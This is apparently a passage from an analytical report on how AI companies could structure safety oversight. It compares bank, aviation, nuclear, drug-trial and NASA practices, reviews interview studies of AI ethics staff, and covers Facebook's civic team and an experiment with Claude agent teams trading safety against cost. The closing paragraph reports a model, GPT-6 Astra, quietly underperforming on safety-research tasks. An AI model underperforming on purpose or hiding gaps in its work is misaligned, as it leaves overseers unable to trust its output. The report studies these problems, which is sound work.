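| Banks | Losses, bad loans, capital | Bank supervisors | Continuous trading | Many, including former bankers and auditors |
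| Airliners | Crashes, tested safety margins | Aviation regulators | Years for a new model | Some, but too few at the FAA for the 737 MAX |
| Nuclear power | Radiation releases, estimated risk of a meltdown | Nuclear regulators | Years | Engineers from other power stations |
| Drug trials | Deaths and illness in each group | Drug agencies, ethics committees | Years | University doctors and statisticians |
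| Google's online services | Failed requests | None needed for the error budget | Days or less | Reliability engineers |
| Frontier AI | Some for misuse, none for loss of control | Limited duties in the EU and California | Weeks or months | Small non-profits and government institutes |

AI companies are furthest behind on agreed measures of harm. A trial board can count deaths in two similar groups of patients, but an evaluator has nothing comparable to count when judging whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. Where a test is possible and a model fails a dangerous task in all *n* attempts, the result rules out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above roughly 3/*n*. Twenty failures in 20 attempts are therefore compatible with a true success rate of about one in seven. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 attempts without a success, and those attempts must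 resemble what a determined attacker would try.

An error budget would work better for everyday misuse such as fraud or harassment, where each failure does limited damage and a safeguards team can count its filters' mistakes. For example, a company could stop adding features to a product once more than an agreed share of test attacks succeeded. For weapons, it could use the same rule only as an early warning, long before any harm occurred.

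Outside regulators matter partly because they make internal safety staff harder to ignore. A drug company listens to its named safety person knowing that an inspector may arrive, and a sponsor that rejected a trial board's advice would later have to explain itself to a drug agency. AI companies face far less outside pressure, since neither the European Code of Practice nor California's law requires inspections of every training run. Boeing's case is also a warning for any future AI regulator, because a regulator that depends on a company's employees for its knowledge is affected by whatever pressure those employees are under.

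Boeing took more than five years to bring the 737 MAX from launch to certification, while an AI company may release its next model within weeks. A committee that needs several months to study a system cannot keep up, and what it learns about one model may not apply to the next. Some checks can keep up. Google's error budgets work with daily releases because managers decide before a release what will happen if it fails. Quick releases are therefore a reason to agree on thresholds early rather than rely on people, however wise, to weigh everything just before launch.

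It is harder to say whether enough people understand frontier models without having built them. Much of the expertise is inside the companies, as Apollo Research conceded about training runs. But even a model's builders learn what it can do largely by testing it, and outsiders can learn to test models too. The nuclear operators' practice of borrowing inspectors from competitors is attractive because it supplies experts who have no stake in the launch. OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when each tested the other's released models. Sending researchers to examine a competitor's unreleased model during training would be much harder, because AI companies guard their methods and electricity companies have little reason to.

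### Which lessons survive

The banking commission's rule on dismissal is the safest lesson to borrow, because it does not depend on any of the four conditions. A company could require its independent directors to agree before anyone dismisses or reassigns its head of safety or cuts that person's pay. Boeing's experience with its certification staff shows that the protection must also cover engineers whose managers set their salaries. A company could make these changes without better tests for dangerous abilities or a slower release schedule.

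The Columbia board recommended that the technical authority get its funds from above the shuttle programme, so that a manager with a launch date to meet could not cut them. The equivalent at an AI company is a supply of chips that the head of research does not allocate. The authority would also define what counted as an anomaly, and this power applies even more directly to AI companies. If the people training a model decide which strange results count as bugs in the test, they are in much the same position as the shuttle managers who got used to falling foam.

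Trial boards and error budgets both support writing down the threshold before the test. In the water-plant example, a company would decide in advance whether 3 successes in 20 attempts is too many. It would also need a rule about retesting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unsafe model has a one-in-four chance of passing an alignment test. If the company keeps making small changes that don't fix the problem and retesting, the chance that at least one of four versions passes is about 68%. A company that launches the first version to pass will probably launch an unsafe one, even if nobody lies or overrules the evaluators.

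A veto carries over less well to AI companies. The employee who certifies batches of medicine can veto their release, and this works because a written specification decides nearly every case. Safety staff at an AI company could have the same power over the few questions that already have clear answers, such as whether the required tests were done and whether monitoring is on. For a judgement such as how much deception in a model is too much, the 2006 launch of Discovery is the better precedent. The objectors recorded their votes, and the person who overruled them had to take responsibility for the decision. NASA is a public agency and newspapers soon reported the dispute, but an AI company would have to arrange for someone outside its management to read the objection.

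Among the arguments that hold up, the one for having safety staff report to the board has the weakest evidence from banks. That evidence comes from seven banks that did well and six that did badly in one crisis. Ellul and Yerramilli's larger sample supports a broader and more expensive arrangement, with a high-ranking, highly paid risk officer and directors who know the business and meet often.

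## What studies inside technology companies have found

Technology companies publish little about how their safety staff spend their days, so most of what outsiders know comes from interviews. The interviewees usually worked on "AI ethics" or "responsible AI" rather than on catastrophic risks. Their position was much like that of an evaluator at an AI company, because they had to persuade colleagues facing a launch date to spend time on work that might delay it.

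### Influence without authority

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) based *Owning Ethics* on fieldwork and interviews with 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and headquarters or large offices in California. They called these people "ethics owners", after the corporate term for the person responsible for a project across departments. The job was so new in 2019 that companies did not know where to put it. The owners were unsure whether they should report to an executive who looks inward, such as the chief technology officer, or one who deals with the outside world, such as the chief legal counsel. Nearly all thought public pressure was a main reason their jobs existed.

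*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews from late 2019 with 26 people, 21 of them in the United States, at 19 organisations. Fourteen worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did the work as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Their organisations mostly acted after bad publicity, so some interviewees asked in meetings what would happen if investigative journalists found out. In several cases, managers created a full-time team only after volunteers had looked for bias in models that were about to go into use.

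*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at companies with between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. Product teams were generally friendly to these staff. But despite their official titles, the staff could seldom require a change before a launch, and they had to ask product managers for the time or money for work such as relabeling a faulty dataset. One staff member avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product.

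Persuasion worked best on people who already agreed, so ethics staff gave more time to the teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on the others. As a result, the most careless teams probably got the least scrutiny. A written right for reviewers to examine every product before launch would prevent this, regardless of whom the reviewers reported to. A few interviewees worked at companies with a similar system, which required an assessment early in each project and a committee's approval for sensitive uses, and most of them liked it.

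Rakova and her colleagues also ran a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted individual employees, oversight committees and board members all to have a veto that nobody could overrule. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so their answer was predictable. They also did not have to explain how a company would work if so many people could stop a product.

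### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

Teams tended to consult ethics staff after training a model and shortly before releasing it, when a serious objection meant rushed changes or a missed deadline. Ethics staff who joined at the design stage told Ali and colleagues that their suggestions could change a product's direction with little resistance. This supports the argument for putting safety staff inside model development, though the same interviewees wanted senior management to make early review compulsory and did not expect working near the engineers to be enough.

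Performance measures were a second obstacle. Companies set a few central targets, such as revenue or monthly users, and promoted people for meeting them. An intern at a company that made its money from users' attention had to find proof that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by limiting it, but he never saw evidence that strong. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed also lacked a measure that captured what their work achieved, and some thought that misleading measures did more harm than missing ones. The ethics owners' meetings in 2019 had nearly always returned to the problem of how to include ethics in annual staff reviews.

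When ethics staff recommended tools that compare a model's accuracy across groups of people, engineers asked whether 80% or 85% was good enough, and often nobody could tell them. Setting a threshold before a test, as drug trials do, protects a decision from pressure only if someone can first justify a particular threshold.

Frequent reorganisations caused a different problem. The same intern had three managers in three months and could not find out which projects the company had already tried. Staff who rely on persuasion lose the most from a reorganisation, because their influence depends largely on knowing whom to talk to. Arguments about closing or transferring safety teams at AI companies usually concern where the staff end up, but a move in either direction breaks some of the relationships through which safety staff learn about problems and get them fixed.

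Without rules to rely on, individuals carried the risk. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to discover a serious problem close to a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. He thought the people companies asked to deliver such news were too junior to make the decision.

### Whom the interviews missed

Ali and her colleagues contacted more than 150 people. Many refused, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the study probably missed the people who worked under the strictest secrecy. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated. The interviews are also hard to interpret because staff in almost any department will tell an interviewer that the company gives their work too little priority.

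The few conversations with people outside the fairness and ethics teams are valuable. A director at one large company told an interviewer that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racially biased algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI or AI-ethics team at their company. The sample is tiny, but the managers had no reason to exaggerate how little they knew.

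Later research covers far more people. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. More than 120 of them reported that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. This evidence is weaker than the count suggests, because most of the studies share the weaknesses of the early ones. Interviews were used in 106 of them, with 27 people on average, and only two studies ran controlled experiments.

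The review also found progress. Before 2023, staff mostly tested models for unfairness on their own initiative or after a public incident, while more recent studies describe regular procedures and specialised jobs. Some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought companies had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Pointing to existing and expected laws was among the best ways to get money from managers. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the subject from inside a company, but their employer has an interest in it.

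*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a project at one technology organisation, where researchers set out to improve templates, checklists and audits for responsible AI (RAI). They concluded that the more pressing problem was that staff were disconnected from these tools and resisted using them. Opponents of a separate safety department expect this problem, though the evidence comes from a single organisation.

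None of this research is a good guide to the frontier companies. The 2019 study covered companies with more than 1,000 employees and the 2023 study companies with at least about 6,000, so neither could have included OpenAI or Anthropic, which were much smaller at the time of the interviews. Participants in the study by Rakova and colleagues had been at their organisations for more than five years on average, far longer than most staff at OpenAI or Anthropic. Safety researchers at frontier companies are also better paid and better known than most ethics staff, and their chief executives call safety part of the mission, so low status may trouble them less. Launch pressure probably troubles them more, because launches come closer together.

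### Facebook's civic integrity team

Facebook, now Meta, had a civic integrity team, led by Samidh Chakrabarti, that dealt with election misinformation and other political harms on its network. *Time* reported in 2021 that the team's members followed an informal oath to put the public's interest before Facebook's. In early December 2020, a month after the American presidential election, Facebook dissolved the team and moved its members to other teams.

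The company described this as an expansion. Guy Rosen, its vice president of integrity, denied that Facebook had disbanded the team and said it had joined a larger central integrity team so that methods from election work could help with other subjects, such as health. Frances Haugen, a former product manager on the civic team, gave *60 Minutes* a different account in October 2021. As she understood it, Facebook was telling staff that the election had passed without riots and that the company no longer needed the team. The decision convinced her that Facebook would not invest enough to keep its network from being dangerous, and she later gave thousands of internal documents to regulators and journalists.

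Five weeks after the change, a crowd stormed the US Capitol. Some of the groups that had disputed the election result had grown on Facebook. According to an internal report that BuzzFeed News published in April 2021, the company had treated them one by one instead of recognising a single movement. The report attributed much of the failure to rules that Facebook had written for fake accounts and individual posts. These rules were older than the reorganisation, though a dedicated team might still have connected the cases sooner. Specialists had also lost arguments while the team still existed. A data scientist who left in December 2020 wrote in a farewell note, also obtained by BuzzFeed News, that senior decision-makers had stifled promising safety measures because they feared the public and political reaction.

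The case is better evidence of how closing a team affects employees' trust than of whether it causes harm. Rosen may have been right that election specialists were useful elsewhere, and the company may have kept all of them. Haugen still saw the closure as a sign of the company's priorities, and some people at OpenAI saw the end of its Superalignment team in much the same way.

### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

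Interviews and single cases cannot show what would have happened if a company had assigned responsibility differently. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested different arrangements with AI agents, which researchers can reorganise repeatedly. They compared one agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers. The manager divided the job into eight parts, and the programmers had no direct contact with one another. The researchers ran the experiment with five versions of Claude, usually about 30 times for each arrangement, and all the agents in a team used the same version.

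In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients, which would raise the average cost to $1,445, and the budget covered treatment for only 14. The agents had to choose between safety and cost. In a second task, which involved a news recommender, they had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones.

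Teams usually chose less safety than a single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught about 16 fewer of the 28 sepsis cases than the single agent's, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and at most 5 with the other two models. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five.

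The researchers then changed who was responsible for safety. In one version, the manager made one programmer the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file. In another, every programmer was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. In a third, the manager wrote a safety document for everyone before dividing up the work. The table gives the average improvement over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

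| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles that were not misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | +24 | +12 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26 | +2 (may be chance) |
| Team with a safety document | +15 | +5 |
| Team with both | +32 | +9 |

Making everyone responsible did not close the gap on the sepsis task, and neither did having the agents review one another's work or refer their concerns to the manager. To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts. Agents in ordinary teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they less often saw that it was missing patients, and when they did see it they were less likely to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between the team and the single agent on the sepsis task. They accounted for only 16% on the news task, which could be due to chance.

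A further test had agents write consulting proposals, some for unsavoury clients, such as one that wanted to evade sanctions. The ethics lead was outside the team's chain of command but had authority over the team. With Claude Opus 4.1, that lead alone raised the team's ethics scores above a single agent's. The programmers' safety lead had been a member of the team, so the results favour neither an embedded nor an independent position. Both leads had a duty to look at the whole job and the power to change it.

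Psychologists have observed people leaving a problem for one another to handle. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who believed nobody else was listening, 85% reported it before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. The experiment involved strangers in an emergency, not colleagues with assigned jobs, but the result makes it plausible that a company where safety is "everyone's job" will miss faults that no one team is responsible for.

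The agents are a poor model of employees in other ways. An AI safety lead has no bonus, shares or next job to lose, and no manager who promised customers a release date. The experiment therefore leaves out the pressure that the case for an independent chain of command depends on. Human programmers would also talk to each other, and some would ignore a colleague who rewrote their files. Even among the Claude models, the lead's benefit on the sepsis task ranged from 79 points with Mythos Preview to nothing with Opus 4.1, so we have little reason to expect any particular number to hold for people. The results apply more directly to companies that use teams of agents to write their software, as AI companies increasingly do.

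AI companies also use models to do safety research, and in November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did this work worse than capabilities research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when the work looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference, according to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI found no evidence of deliberate obstruction and thought excessive caution was the most likely explanation, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. Even so, a safety team that relies on such a model could receive its full share of chips and still get less done than the researchers building the next model.
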